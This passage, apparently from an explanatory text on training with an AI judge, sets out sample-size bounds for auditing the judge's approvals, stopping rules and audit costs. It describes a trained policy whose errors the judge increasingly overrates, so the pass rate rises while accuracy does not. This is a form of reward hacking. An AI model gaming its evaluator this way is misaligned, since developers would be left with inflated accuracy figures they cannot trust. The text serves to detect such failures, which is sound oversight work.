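If a share w of all approvals is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no mistakes is (1 − w)^300. For w = 1% the chance is 4.9%, and for larger values it is smaller still. So if the sample is clean, the 95% upper bound on wrong approvals is about 1%. A useful shortcut for any clean sample is 3 divided by its size. If the sample does contain mistakes, the bound rises:

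| Wrong approvals among 300 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

The bound hardly depends on the size of the file, so 300 labels limit the estimated error rate about as tightly for a million approvals as for 10,000. But a 1% error rate in a million approvals means 10,000 wrong answers. A clean sample can also miss a rare flaw that later becomes common. If 1 approval in 200 is wrong in a way that the judge overrates, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no examples, and the earlier best-of-n calculation showed how quickly selection can multiply such errors.

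The developer has to fix the sample size in advance and report every audit. Auditing batches until one passes proves little, because if ten batches are each 1% wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one sample will contain no errors.

The sample must also come from the current model, because a judge's error rates can differ before and after the policy is trained, as they did between the two models Fiedler compared. When the policy changes, the audit needs new answers and new gold labels. A developer who replaces only the judge can keep the old answers and gold labels and have the new judge assess those answers.

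### Stopping rules

During training, the most useful figure is the gap between the pass rate and the audited accuracy. The developer measures it by auditing a random sample of all outputs, including rejected ones.

If the judge's error rates stay the same, the gap between its pass rate and the policy's accuracy should change predictably as the policy improves. The example judge's pass rate is 22 points too high for a model that is 20% accurate, 10 points too high at 50% and exactly right at 75%. A constant gap is therefore a warning sign when the pass rate is rising. If the pass rate climbs from 42% to 60%, accuracy should now be 50% at the original error rates. If the gap is still 22 points, accuracy is only 38%, and the judge has become more lenient towards the policy's mistakes.

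A developer could set rules like these before the run:

1. Audit 300 outputs before training starts, and record the pass rate, the accuracy and both of the judge's error rates.
2. Audit 300 new outputs at fixed intervals, and straight away if the pass rate jumps.
3. Pause if the accuracy is lower than the original error rates predict, by more than sampling error can explain.
4. Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint if the pass rate has risen over two audits and accuracy has not.

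In the earlier stale-calibration example, the gap had grown from 22 points to 46 by partway through training. With 300 outputs in each audit, a change of up to about 8 points could be chance. The 24-point increase is well beyond that range, so the run should stop.

Smaller failures are harder to catch. The gap can also be small because many false approvals and false rejections cancel out, so the developer should record both counts. The developer should set the rules before training starts, because a good pass rate makes it tempting to excuse a wide gap.

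### The cost, and tasks without gold labels

These safeguards can take more resources than the training decisions they protect. In Wahi's run on 100 cases, the models that diagnosed, drafted and judged a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation used about 45 million. Human time is usually the larger problem. A baseline audit and four later ones, with 300 outputs each, need 1,500 labels, or 250 hours of work at ten minutes per label. For arithmetic or well-tested code, a program can do the same job with almost no labor or computation.

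A developer can save some of that time by checking a few items first. If half of the first 25 approvals are wrong, the developer has no reason to label the other 275. When each label takes an expert an hour, only a smaller audit may be practical. If 60 approvals are checked and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. With 15, the number of directories that people scored in Wahi's benchmark, the bound is about 18%. Wahi skips the held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases because one case would change the score so much.

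An audit needs only a few hundred gold labels, however many verdicts it covers, so it is possible even where people can't label every output. This answers a more serious objection, that gold labels are unavailable where judges are most needed, since a developer might not need a judge if people could easily label the outputs. Experts can mark a sample of legal judgments even if they could never mark 100,000 of them. For matters of preference, a survey of a suitable group of people can supply the labels.

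On some tasks, even experts with plenty of time can't tell whether an answer is right. A developer can still insert known mistakes into answers and count how many the judge catches, or test the policy on similar but easier tasks with known answers. Neither method shows how the judge handles the policy's own mistakes on the original task, which may be subtler than the mistakes a person would think to insert. The objection therefore holds for these tasks, and although a developer may decide that training on the approvals is worth the risk, they have no basis for publishing an accuracy figure.
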